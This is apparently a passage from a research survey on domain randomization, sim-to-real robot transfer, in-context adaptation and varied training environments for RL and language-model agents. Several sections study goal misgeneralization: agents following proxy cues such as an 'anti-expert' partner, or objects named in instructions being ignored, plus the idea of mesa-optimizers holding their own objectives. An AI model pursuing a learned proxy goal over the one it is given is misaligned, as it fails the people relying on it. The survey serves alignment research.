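Five years later, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, replaced randomized robot physics with a short measurement. They hold a robot's body off the ground, swing its legs for about 20 seconds, and record the joint angles. A search program then runs 4,096 simulated copies of the robot at a time and adjusts each joint's inertia, damping, friction and position offset, plus one overall delay, until the simulated legs move like the real ones. A typical robot has 49 of these numbers to fit. Training still varies the terrain,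 the ground friction and random pushes, which the researchers can't measure in advance.

The tests used ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A policy trained without a model of the motors could not walk forwards reliably, and a crane had to catch the robot. A policy trained in the fitted simulator walked at about 0.85 metres per second when the commanded speed was 1 metre per second.

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) write in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that randomizing the robot model has fallen out of practice because too much of it makes policies overcautious. Their position paper, from a humanoid robot company and a university, does not survey the field. However, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, call domain randomization the most widely adopted way of moving policies to real robots.

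Recent projects mostly combine the two remedies. For a four-legged Unitree Go1, *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) varies foot friction, body mass and starting positions by 5 to 20 percent, but it also models the motors with a neural network, and transfer was difficult without that network. For a robot arm and hand, *AdaDexTrack* (2026) measures the stiffness and damping of each joint and randomizes around the measured values, with wider ranges for the mass and friction of the object in the hand. For humanoids, *Contact-UAN* (2026) replaces motor randomization with a correction learned from the robot's own data. ADR is also still used, for example in *EigenDEXplore* (2026), which trains a simulated hand to turn a large cube.

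Engineers still choose many randomization factors after watching a robot misbehave. *HuMBLE* (2026) randomizes joint friction for the humanoid Atlas because its ankles tend to stick. When a Unitree G1 humanoid walked with stiff ankles, the researchers added rough ground, but only halfway through training, so that the robot could first learn the intended style of movement on a flat floor.

A simulator's settings can't reproduce every difference between simulation and reality. Cha and colleagues trained a 100-kilogram humanoid with randomized friction, masses, motor properties, delays and pushes. It walked well on a laboratory floor, but every policy trained this way fell on a soft gym mat six centimetres thick. Simulators often don't let users change the softness of the ground during training, so Cha and colleagues instead applied extra forces to the joints and bodies of half the simulated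 robots. For each of these robots, a new random neural network in each episode computed the forces from the robot's current state. All the policies trained with these disturbances crossed the mat, although none had trained on a simulated one.

### The cost of ranges that are too wide

Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, measured the harm on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2 carrying a load of about a third of its weight. They trained one policy with ordinary ranges, a second with wider ranges, and a third with ordinary ranges centred on parameters estimated from the robot's own movements. The table gives each policy's error on the real robot as a multiple of the first policy's.

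| Task | Wider ranges | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Jump forward 85 cm | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Jump and turn 135 degrees | 1.40 | 0.37 |
| Follow velocity commands | 1.06 | 0.58 |
| Follow tilt commands | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Wider ranges made both jumps much less accurate but improved the robot's control of its tilt. A jump of exactly 85 centimetres needs a push suited to this robot and its load, and training on wider ranges may have produced a compromise instead. Estimating the parameters helped in every task.

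Bjelonic and colleagues report that randomizing robot physics also increases energy use. Without it, ANYmal learned to walk with straighter knees and used 32 percent less energy, for its weight and the distance covered, than an older version of the robot running an earlier controller. Some of the saving may therefore come from other changes.

The evidence from other robots is weaker. *AffordSim* (2026) trained models to put a banana on a plate, varying the objects' positions over larger and larger areas. In real tests within a 10-centimetre area, the best model succeeded 30 percent of the time after training on a 10-centimetre range, 50 percent after 20 centimetres and 40 percent after 30. Each setting had ten trials, so the drop from 50 to 40 percent reflects one more failure. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) found no clear benefit from randomizing the strength of the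 motors' responses.

A randomization range can also exclude the real value. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes legged robots that trained with loads heavier than the real one, then held their bodies too high and tipped over. Robots that trained on floors with too much grip slipped on real floors. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore advises engineers to identify the important physics first and randomize what remains uncertain.

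### Successful transfer and the robot's goal

These robots usually receive their goal as an input. Peng and colleagues' policy received the coordinates of the target, OpenAI's hand received the desired position of the cube and its faces, and Bjelonic and colleagues rewarded their robot for matching a commanded velocity. The tests measure how well the robot achieves the goal it is given.

Drawing targets at random excludes some proxies. An arm that always pushed the puck to the middle of the table would have earned little reward. Randomizing the 95 physical parameters did not contribute to this, since none of them affected where the puck had to go. If the target had always been in one corner, the arm could have ignored the target's coordinates, and varying friction, mass and delay would not have corrected it.

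Transfer tests also rarely give a robot the chance to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Peng and colleagues' policy, for example, received the positions of one puck and one target. If a walking robot's training commands were always slow on stairs and fast on flat ground, the robot could learn to set its speed by the terrain. It would then pass any test that paired commands with terrain in the same way. A test could reveal the problem only if the robot were told to climb stairs quickly or cross a flat floor slowly.

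ADR could even keep an agent from unlearning a proxy goal. If ADR varied the coin's position in CoinRun, starting from the right-hand end of the level, an agent that runs right would still often hit the coin after a small displacement, so ADR would widen the range. Once the coin was far enough away for the agent to miss it often, performance at the limit of the range would fall, and ADR would stop widening the range or narrow it. The agent might learn to seek the coin before then. If it didn't, ADR would exclude the levels that could correct it, whereas minimax regret training would select them.

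OpenAI's robot hand sometimes turned the wrong face of the cube. The best policies usually turned it back and then made the intended move, which suggests a control error rather than a different goal.

Models that learn from demonstrations and take instructions in words provide clearer cases of a robot skilfully doing the wrong thing. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) left the scene unchanged but changed the instruction to name a different object that the robot could see and reach. The robots often still handled the original object, both in simulation and in the real world. In one set of simulated tasks, four models still succeeded 49 to 82 percent of the time when a noun in the instruction was replaced with a random one. They had apparently learned to infer the task from the scene, because this had worked reliably in training.

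Xing and colleagues' robot arm made the same mistake when the camera position had predicted the object in training. Varying the lighting or the arm's friction would not have broken that link. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) observes that more data helps with such shortcuts only when it adds the relevant variation.

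## Agents that learn to adapt within an episode

OpenAI credited part of its robot hand's success to the network's memory. Memory lets an agent work out which environment it is in and act accordingly, instead of compromising like the robot that walked slowly on every floor. This is called in-context adaptation, because the agent's behaviour changes during an episode while the network's weights stay fixed.

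### Inferring a hidden factor

Suppose a machine has two levers, one that pays a coin on 80 percent of pulls and one that pays on 20 percent. An agent gets ten pulls per episode. If the left lever is the good one in every training episode, the agent can always pull left and collect 8 coins on average, and a memory would not help it. If the designer instead picks the good lever at random for each episode, with no visible sign, any sequence of pulls fixed in advance, including always pulling left, earns only 5 coins on average.

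An agent with memory can use the results of its earlier pulls. The odds that the left lever is good start at 1 to 1. A coin from the left lever is four times as likely if that lever is the good one, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds by four. An empty pull divides them by four. Pulls of the right lever have the opposite effects. The table shows one possible episode.

| Pull | Lever | Result | Odds that left is good | Probability |
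|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Coin | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | Left | Nothing | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | Left | Nothing | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 4 | Right | Coin | 1 to 16 | 6% |

Both levers are equally informative here, so the best policy is to pull whichever is more likely to be the good one. This policy collects about 7.2 coins per episode.

The training distribution determines the starting odds. If the left lever is good in 99 percent of training episodes, the odds start at 99 to 1, and an ideal agent switches only when unrewarded pulls of the left lever outnumber rewarded ones by four. If the left lever is good in every training episode, no number of unrewarded pulls would make the agent switch.

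In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) turned this reasoning into a training method. At every step, their network received its previous action and reward along with the current observation. It kept its memory across several episodes in the same environment, and the researchers cleared it only when they drew a new environment. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the weights throughout training. Within one environment, only the activity in the network's memory changed, and it acted as a second, much faster learning algorithm.

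They tested the method on machines with up to 50 levers, drawing each lever's payout rate at random between 0 and 100 percent. The table compares the method's average winnings with those from random pulls and the Gittins index, a rule optimal for a closely related problem.

| Levers | Pulls | Random | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
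| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In the hardest case, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the choices of the Gittins index, and it then did as well as that rule. The network could therefore carry out a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues studied how close such agents come to ideal inference. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-lever tasks, all simple enough to calculate the Bayes-optimal policy, which gets the highest average reward across the distribution of tasks. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents.

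Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the two kinds of agent stored. For a machine whose levers either pay or don't, an optimal agent needs to remember only how many times each lever has paid and how many times it hasn't. They trained a translator between these tallies and the network's memory. Translating from the network to the tallies worked very well, but the reverse was less accurate, probably because the networks kept unnecessary detail. For example, a network might store the coin flips heads-tails-heads differently from tails-heads-heads, although the counts are the same.

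The match holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training finds it. Mikulik and colleagues caution that either condition may fail in more complex tasks. Even when both hold, the policy is optimal only for the training distribution. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. It proposes training agents to behave differently when they recognize that they lack knowledge.

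Randomizing a factor does not always make memory useful. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, simulated a grid with a hidden wind that pushes an agent towards one wall. In the open, the agent drifts downwind, so its current position is enough to infer the wind. Once the agent is against the downwind wall, the wind no longer moves it.

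Smirnov and colleagues measured how much knowing the wind would improve a prediction of the next step. With strong winds, the gain was 0.87 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) when they weighted all positions and winds equally, but only 0.08 nats in the situations that a randomly moving agent reached. Moving the agent to a random place every two steps raised the gain from 0.08 to 0.72 nats, because the agent's position then revealed much less about the wind. They did not train any policies, and a trained agent would visit different places.

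### What the robot hand remembered

OpenAI looked for adaptation in 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube up to 50 times. According to *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, the hand became faster over the first few flips and settled at about 4 seconds each, 1.6 seconds less than the first flip took. These averages include only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise the hand could have seemed to improve just because trials in difficult environments ended early.

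In some trials, the researchers interfered after the tenth flip and again after the thirtieth. When they erased the network's memory, the next flip took much longer, and then the hand recovered its speed. The simulated physics had not changed, so the network must have been using something stored in its memory. When they drew new physics parameters instead, the hand also became more likely to fail for a while.

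Disabling a random joint partway through a trial caused failures to rise sharply and then gradually decline, but the hand never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was broken from the start. OpenAI suggests that the memory may have retained information from before the damage, or that the hand had less time to adjust.

The hand had not been trained to store the cube's size or mass. To find out what its memory contained, the researchers trained a small separate network to predict from it whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The predictions were close to chance at the start of a trial but more than 80 percent correct within seconds. Predictions about the cube's mass were only 50 to 60 percent correct, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns a Rubik's cube carefully.

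The memory also held more information in policies trained with wider randomization. Across four policies for the simpler block task, ordered from narrowest to widest randomization, accuracy for block size was 68, 75, 79 and 83 percent. The policies with wider randomization had also trained for longer, which may explain part of the increase.

All of this information concerned physics. The hand received its goal as an input, so it did not have to infer what the designers wanted.

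### From recalling tasks to solving new ones

An agent that identifies its environment might only be recognizing one from its training. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied whether transformers, the type of network behind language models, can learn new tasks or only recognize ones from training. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The transformer received up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs x and an output equal to w · x plus noise, and had to predict each output from the examples before it. The researchers trained it on a fixed set of M tasks and then tested it on new ones.

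They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The first assumes that w is one of the M training tasks, and averages those tasks with weights proportional to

exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²),

where Eᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the same kind of inference as with the levers, but with M possibilities instead of two. The second predictor, ridge regression, allows w to be any list of numbers, so it can also solve tasks that were not in the training set.

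With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the predictor that recalls training tasks and did badly on new ones. It became more like ridge regression as the number of tasks grew. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of the same tasks made the transformer more like the predictor that recalls them, while above it, the extra training made the transformer more like ridge regression.

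For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. It roughly doubled each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the length of the list, from 8 to 16 to 32. Penalizing large weights lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

These results limit the claim that training leads to Bayes-optimal agents. When the training tasks come from a fixed list, the Bayes-optimal predictor for training is one that memorizes the list. Above the threshold, the transformers solved new tasks because they fell short of that optimum. Mikulik and colleagues avoided this issue by drawing a new task each time from a continuous range.

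Later research confirms the shift and adds conditions. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found it consistently in several kinds of prediction task. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied both the number of tasks and how much they differed. Transformers trained on many similar tasks handled new tasks of the same kind but failed on more distant ones. The maze agents failed in a similar way when the cheese had moved often but only short distances during training.

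A model can also lose its ability to solve new tasks with further training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) estimates a critical diversity of about 7,000 tasks in its setting. A model trained on fewer may generalize for a while and later fall back on memorized tasks. The time before it falls back grows roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of tasks, so it quadruples each time the gap between K and 7,000 halves. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks likewise rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

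Nobody appears to have found such a threshold in reinforcement learning or in a general-purpose language model. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them. In reinforcement learning, *Vintix* (2025) trained one model on 87 tasks and found that it could not yet handle significantly new ones, although it reached 47 percent of expert performance on a new door-unlocking task. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that more diverse training environments improved results, but entirely new environments remained hard for every method. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies the approach to language models, training them over repeated episodes of games such as Minesweeper and testing them on others,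 such as Mastermind.

### Trusting a partner that was always right

An agent could infer its goal in the same way. In CoinRun, the coin earns the reward in every episode, so an agent with memory has nothing to learn about the goal within an episode. If a designer changed which object earned reward between episodes and let the agent observe its rewards, the agent would have to find out which object to pursue. But it would learn to use whatever evidence worked in training, including cues that might later fail.

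*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google DeepMind trained the agent that followed its partner to coloured spheres in the wrong order. The agent gained a point for each correct sphere and lost a point for each wrong one. The hidden order worked in either direction, so with five spheres the agent had a one in 12 chance of guessing it.

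During training, the agent's partner was an expert bot that vanished and reappeared at random. The agent received no reward for following the bot, but an additional training objective, the attention loss, trained the network to track the bot's position. Agents trained without the expert learned to avoid the spheres altogether. The full method, MEDAL-ADR, is named after its components: memory, the expert, the expert's dropout, the attention loss, and Automatic Domain Randomization.

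The trained agent followed the expert and repeated the route from memory once the expert was gone. In 1,000 trials, every complete circuit it made went in the direction the expert had shown. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports that the agent could follow a bot with 50 percent noise in its movements, although it had never trained with a noisy bot.

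Shah and colleagues tested the agent with an "anti-expert", a partner that led it the wrong way. The agent kept following the anti-expert and losing points, although it could observe its rewards. Ideally, it would have followed the anti-expert to the first two spheres, registered the penalty at the second, and started to explore. Its skill at steering around obstacles made the result worse, because standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1 point. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent also kept repeating a wrong route that a bot had shown it, even after the bot was gone.

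Randomization had varied the terrain, the obstacles, and the bot's speed and absences, but the bot had been right in every training episode, just as a left lever might always be good in training. The agent had therefore never gained anything by acting as if the bot might be wrong.

DeepMind's use of Automatic Domain Randomization (ADR) may have strengthened the agent's dependence on the expert. In a small, flat world without ADR, an agent first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and finally to find the order by experimenting on its own, at which point it scored well with or without the expert. When ADR was allowed to enlarge the world, the agent never reached the last stage. ADR widened its ranges according to how much the agent benefited from the expert, so the agent kept training in conditions where imitation helped.

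Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training the agent with varied partners, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, so that it learns whom to copy and when to explore alone. Shah and colleagues repeat the suggestion but don't report testing it on this agent. They tested more diverse training on CoinRun and Monster Gridworld. The 2022 version of DeepMind's paper mentions experiments on how the expert's reliability affects learning to imitate, but it presents the idea that varied partners would correct this fault as a hypothesis.

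If every unreliable partner in training were red, the agent could learn to distrust red partners and still follow all the others. If reliable and unreliable partners looked and moved alike, it would have to judge them by the rewards it received during the episode.

### Does the agent contain an optimizer?

An agent that explores, draws conclusions and then exploits them resembles an optimizer. Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization, a concept from Hubinger and colleagues, as a type of goal misgeneralization in which the trained model runs a search algorithm with an explicitly represented objective. Such a model would compare actions by how well they served that objective, which could differ from the training reward. If the objective were a proxy, better inference would make the agent better at pursuing the proxy.

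There is some evidence that these agents learn an optimizer. The RL² networks learned to balance exploring against exploiting without being programmed to, and did so about as well as rules mathematicians had designed for the purpose. The DeepMind agent in the small world learned to test possible orders for the circuit and eventually completed it more efficiently than the expert.

However, none of these abilities requires search. An agent can play the two levers optimally by keeping a tally and following a rule that maps the tally to a lever, without representing an objective or comparing plans. Mikulik and colleagues compared memory contents and the resulting actions, which can't distinguish a network that searches from one that has learned such a rule.

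The anti-expert test is ambiguous too. An agent searching for ways to increase its reward should have left the anti-expert, which counts against that objective. But the agent might have had the objective of staying close to its partner, or it might have been trying to find the right order while always assuming that the partner knew it. It might also have been following a learned habit without searching. Distinguishing these would require looking inside the network for candidate plans and for something that ranks them. Training with unreliable partners could help in all three cases, because an agent that follows a wrong partner loses reward whatever mechanism causes it to follow.

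## XLand and generated worlds as tests of general goals

In CoinRun and the cheese mazes, the agent had the same goal in every training level. A designer can also vary the goal and tell the agent what it is each time. DeepMind did this on a large scale in XLand, a collection of generated 3D worlds. The trained agents could pursue goals they had not been given during training.

### How XLand builds a task

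*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. A generator builds each world by arranging floors and ramps and adding objects in three colours and four shapes. Players can carry objects, and each has a gadget. A freezing gadget holds an object still for 5 seconds. A tagging gadget removes an object or a player for 3 seconds, then returns it to its starting point.

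Each goal is a logical combination of relations such as near, on, seeing and holding. Relations joined by "and" form an option, and a goal can offer several options joined by "or". One possible goal is:

A goal in XLand can give an agent two ways to succeed, such as either holding a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or being near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it.

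The agent earns a point for every time step in which its goal is true, and an episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play. It observes a first-person picture and its own goal in coded form, but not the other players' goals. It doesn't observe its reward either, so it has to judge from the picture whether it is succeeding.

Each goal has three options of three relations each, chosen from about 200 relations, so more than 10¹⁸ different goals are possible. Worlds of 9 by 9 tiles have more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. Training covered a tiny fraction of these goals and layouts. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which came from about 700,000 games (sets of goals, one for each player) and 4,000 worlds.

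Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. The training system therefore tried each proposed task ten times with the agent and ten times with a policy that acted at random. It kept the task only if:

1. the agent rarely got a high score,
2. the agent reliably did better than the random policy, and
3. the random policy scored poorly.

The system also adjusted the thresholds for these tests as training went on. Removing this selection cut the score on the harder test tasks by about 65 percent.

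Training only on tasks where the agent beats a random policy could preserve a proxy goal. If a habit led the agent to the wrong object in some tasks, the agent would receive no reward there, and the system would reject those tasks as too hard. Automatic Domain Randomization could likewise exclude the CoinRun levels that would correct an agent.

### Results and failures in XLand

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 1,678 new combinations of world and game, each with seven different sets of co-players. It earned some reward in 95 percent of these tasks. The researchers examined the rest and found them impossible even for a person. Most required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor. The agent's median score was 112 percent of a benchmark based on the best combination of previously trained agents.

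The researchers also hand-designed 42 tasks, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, and the agent earned reward in 36 of them. In three of the six failures, it had to lead or herd another player to a target. Two others required it to use objects to climb to a higher floor or cross a wide gap. In the sixth, it could see a cube but had no direct route to it.

In some gap tasks, the agent fell into a chasm and couldn't get out. The generator never produced inescapable places during training, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent assumed it could not get trapped. The absence of such places is a fixed feature of training like the ones Shah and colleagues worry about, although falling in looks more like a mistaken expectation about the world than a different goal.

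A little more training corrected at least one failure. In the easier of two tasks where a co-player follows the agent, the agent initially never led the co-player to the target floor. After 100 million more training steps on that task, which took about 30 minutes of computation, the agent did so consistently.

### AdA and the number of training tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) extended XLand by varying its rules. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The paper's agent, AdA, may receive all, some or none of a task's rules. The extended version has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

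AdA plays each task several times in a row. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can adapt in context. In one task, some pairs of objects produce what the agent needs and others lead to a dead end. AdA tried different pairs in its first trials, then repeated the successful combination more efficiently.

AdA's score improved with additional trials on more than 80 percent of 1,000 held-out tasks. Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-made tasks. Both improved at a similar rate, though the people reported a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, such as one that required moving one object with another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand.

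To measure the effect of task variety, the researchers trained agents on two pools:

| Pool | Worlds | Games | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| Large | 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion |

Agents of the same size did better on new tasks after training on the larger pool, and the difference was greater for the larger of two networks. Bauer and colleagues suggest that large networks are especially prone to overfitting small pools. The smaller pool here had 200 million tasks. Because the larger pool had more worlds and more games, the comparison doesn't show which mattered. The researchers trained only one agent for each condition, citing low variation between runs.

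The main AdA agent can have trained on at most about 5 percent of the 25 billion tasks in the large pool. Its training lasted 100 billion steps, and each trial took at least 75 steps, so it could have trained on at most about 1.3 billion tasks, even if none repeated.

AdA's training favoured tasks with high estimated regret, much as minimax regret training does, so it is less likely than the original XLand filter to discard tasks in which a proxy fails. But some of the regret estimates Bauer and colleagues considered rely on errors in the agent's reward predictions, so they could still be low for a task where the agent correctly expected to earn nothing.

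AdA also receives its goal as an input, and has to discover over repeated trials how to reach it. Its improvement is therefore evidence that it can learn how to reach a given goal, but little evidence of whether it would keep to that goal if something else had usually led to reward.

### Banyan and learning after training

XLand and AdA tested agents whose weights no longer changed. But a designer may discover after training that an agent has learned a proxy goal and want to correct it with new levels, so it matters whether a broadly trained agent can still learn. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Banyan, a grid world where an agent combines and transforms objects to make a goal object. The agent sees the whole grid and a description of the goal object, but has to learn the recipe.

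Seth and colleagues can vary the map layout, the objects in a recipe, and which of the recipe's steps depend on which others. They first trained agents on one set of tasks and then switched them to a new set. With more variety of any of these three kinds in the first set, the agents' initial success on the new set was closer to their final success on the old one. In a separate physics task, agents trained on a single assignment of objects lost about 95 percentage points of success at the switch, while agents trained on 1,000 assignments lost about 50.

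The researchers then trained agents on ten sets of tasks in a row, varying the number of layouts and recipe shapes together. With 16 of each, success at the end of a set rose from 69 percent on the first to 94 percent on the tenth. With 256 of each, it rose only from 77 to 81 percent. Yet these agents later reached 93 percent on the first set without training on it again. They were still learning, but their learning helped more with the old tasks than with the new ones.

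Larger networks, a transformer memory and three methods designed for continual learning did not remove the plateau. It also appeared in Kinetix, a set of generated physics puzzles. Seth and colleagues suspect that an agent's early tasks determine which features it learns, and that these features then influence its later learning. They tested one change at a time, so a combination of changes might still remove the plateau.

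None of these tasks involved a proxy goal. But if the same effect applied to goals, an agent trained on very varied levels might change little when corrective levels were added late in training. That would be another reason to randomize a factor from the start, as Brown and Young's results on training order also suggest.

### Worlds produced by learned models

XLand and Banyan contain only what their programmers wrote generators for. A world model, a neural network that predicts what an agent will see after each action, can produce a much wider range of scenes. Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind released in 2025, turns a text prompt into an interactive world that runs at 24 frames per second. Users can change the world with further prompts while it runs.

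Prompts could let a designer ask for a platform game with the coin halfway along the level instead of editing the game's code. This could make structural randomization much easier, although the designer would still have to think of moving the coin.

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) describes SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in November 2025, as an agent that follows instructions in 3D worlds, including ones it has never encountered. According to Particle.news' *DeepMind Unveils SIMA 2, a Gemini-Powered Agent That Learns*, it learned from recordings of people playing commercial games and completes about 65 percent of tasks, compared with 31 percent for the first SIMA. It can also practise in worlds that Genie 3 generates, where Google's language model Gemini sets the tasks and gives feedback on the agent's attempts.

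In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius of NYU calls SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system on several games had not succeeded. However, a completion rate doesn't show whether the agent failed the remaining tasks because it lacked the skill or because it skilfully did what players in the recordings usually did instead.

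Google continued to develop this technology in 2026. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced a prototype that lets US subscribers create and explore worlds. The encyclopedia entry *Genie (AI model)* reports that the self-driving car company Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February for a specialized world model. In August, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) described partnerships with game developers to prototype new kinds of play.

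A learned world model can repeat the same error in every level it generates, whatever the prompt. Genie 3 uses at most about a minute of earlier detail when it generates a frame, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. If objects sometimes changed after more than a minute out of view, an agent could learn not to rely on its memory of where it had left them, and training in more worlds from the same model would reinforce that habit.

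A world model could also reproduce correlations from its own training data. If treasure in game videos usually lies behind a guarded door, the model might put it there even when the prompt doesn't mention a door. Thousands of prompts about castles, caves and spaceships would then vary the scenery, but an agent could still learn to seek guarded doors as a proxy for treasure.

Success is also harder to measure in a world that consists only of generated frames. CoinRun's code records when the agent takes the coin, but generated frames include no such record, so another model has to detect success from the images. If that model counted standing near the coin as taking it, the reward would be wrong in every world.

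### Unseen goals and conflicting cues

An agent that succeeds at a wide range of new goals must be using the goals it receives. An XLand agent that always went to purple spheres, for example, would fail most tasks. Varying the goal therefore rules out proxies that don't depend on it.

Success at an unseen goal doesn't show that an agent is following the goal, because the agent could be following a cue that coincides with it. Suppose a generator always put the object named in the goal on the highest floor. An agent could then succeed at "hold the yellow cube" by climbing to the top and picking up whatever was there, even if that goal had never come up in training. XLand generates worlds and games separately, so it probably doesn't contain this particular cue.

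A test has to make the cue and the stated goal lead to different objects. If an agent was trained with the named object always on the highest floor, a tester could place a purple sphere and a yellow cube with one on the highest floor and the other on a lower floor, then ask for each in turn.

| Sphere | Cube | Request | Agent that follows the goal takes | Agent that follows the cue takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
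| High | Low | Sphere | Sphere | Sphere |
| High | Low | Cube | Cube | Sphere |
| Low | High | Sphere | Sphere | Cube |
| Low | High | Cube | Cube | Cube |

Only the middle two rows distinguish the agents. Asking for each object in the same world also reveals an agent that prefers spheres, since it would take the sphere in all four cases. The tester should also check that the agent can pick up an object from the low floor when the high one is empty, since a failure might otherwise reflect a lack of skill.

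In a related test, Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through an episode. In each of 500 simple tasks, they gave the agent one goal for 450 steps and another for the next 900. Its score on the new goal was almost exactly the same as when they erased its memory at the change, so it did not keep pursuing the earlier goal. But it had pursued that goal for only a minute, whereas a habit from training could have been reinforced over billions of steps.

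In another experiment, the agent could satisfy its goal with either of two spheres, one of which the other player wanted. As training progressed, it increasingly chose the sphere the other player didn't want, although this didn't necessarily earn it more reward on average. Both choices satisfied the stated goal, so this was not misgeneralization, but it shows that agents can develop preferences their goals don't specify.

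In *Encoded but Not in Control* and in Xing and colleagues' experiments, robots that had learned from demonstrations often followed a familiar visual cue when it conflicted with the instruction. XLand agents may be less vulnerable to this, because their goals varied much more independently of the scene.

XLand's agents have habits that could be used to test whether they follow the goals they are given. Stooke and colleagues observed that their agent tags other players who hold an object related to its goal, whatever those players intend. A tester could give it the goal "the opponent holds the purple sphere" and add a co-player that always picks up that sphere. Leaving the co-player alone would earn the agent a point at every step, so an agent that tagged it would lose reward by following its habit instead of its goal.

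## Varied training environments for language model agents

XLand's agents received their goals in coded form, whereas a language model agent gets its goal in ordinary words. It acts by calling tools, such as a search engine, a shopping site or a program that runs typed commands. Developers now train these agents by reinforcement learning in large collections of purpose-built environments. As in the games, what an agent learns depends on which features of those environments vary.

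### What an environment contains

An environment for a language model agent usually has four parts: a written task, a set of tools, a simulated computer or service for the tools to act on, and a grader that assigns the reward. In a coding environment, for example, the task might describe a bug. The tools let the agent read files, edit them and run commands. The grader runs tests and gives a reward if they pass.

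The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a platform that starts a new container for each attempt at a task. The container is an isolated, disposable computer that hosts both the agent's workspace and the program that grades the task. The platform deletes each container after grading, and several thousand run at any moment.

Another piece of software, the harness, connects the model to the environment. It lists the tools, carries out the model's calls, returns the results and selects what to cut when the record of the work gets too long. The same model may have to work in several harnesses, so the harness is another factor that training can vary or hold fixed.

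### More attempts, more tasks or more environments

Developers use "environment scaling" to mean several different things. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a set of executable rules that determine what the agent can do, what happens when it acts, what it observes and what feedback it gets. The paper distinguishes three kinds of scaling, illustrated here with a flight-booking service.

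| Kind of scaling | What grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Attempts at much the same tasks | Booking the same trips thousands of times |
| Task | Goals, constraints and starting conditions under the same rules | Adding cancellations, group bookings and tight budgets |
| Environment | Sets of rules | Adding services with other tools, procedures and error messages |

To count as new, an environment has to differ in a way the agent could notice. Zhang and colleagues measure the difference between environments E and E′ as

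d(E, E′) = the largest value, over policies π, of D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′)),

where z is the record of observations, actions and feedback over a set number of steps, and D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If d is zero, the two are the same environment as far as the agent can tell, even if their code is completely different.

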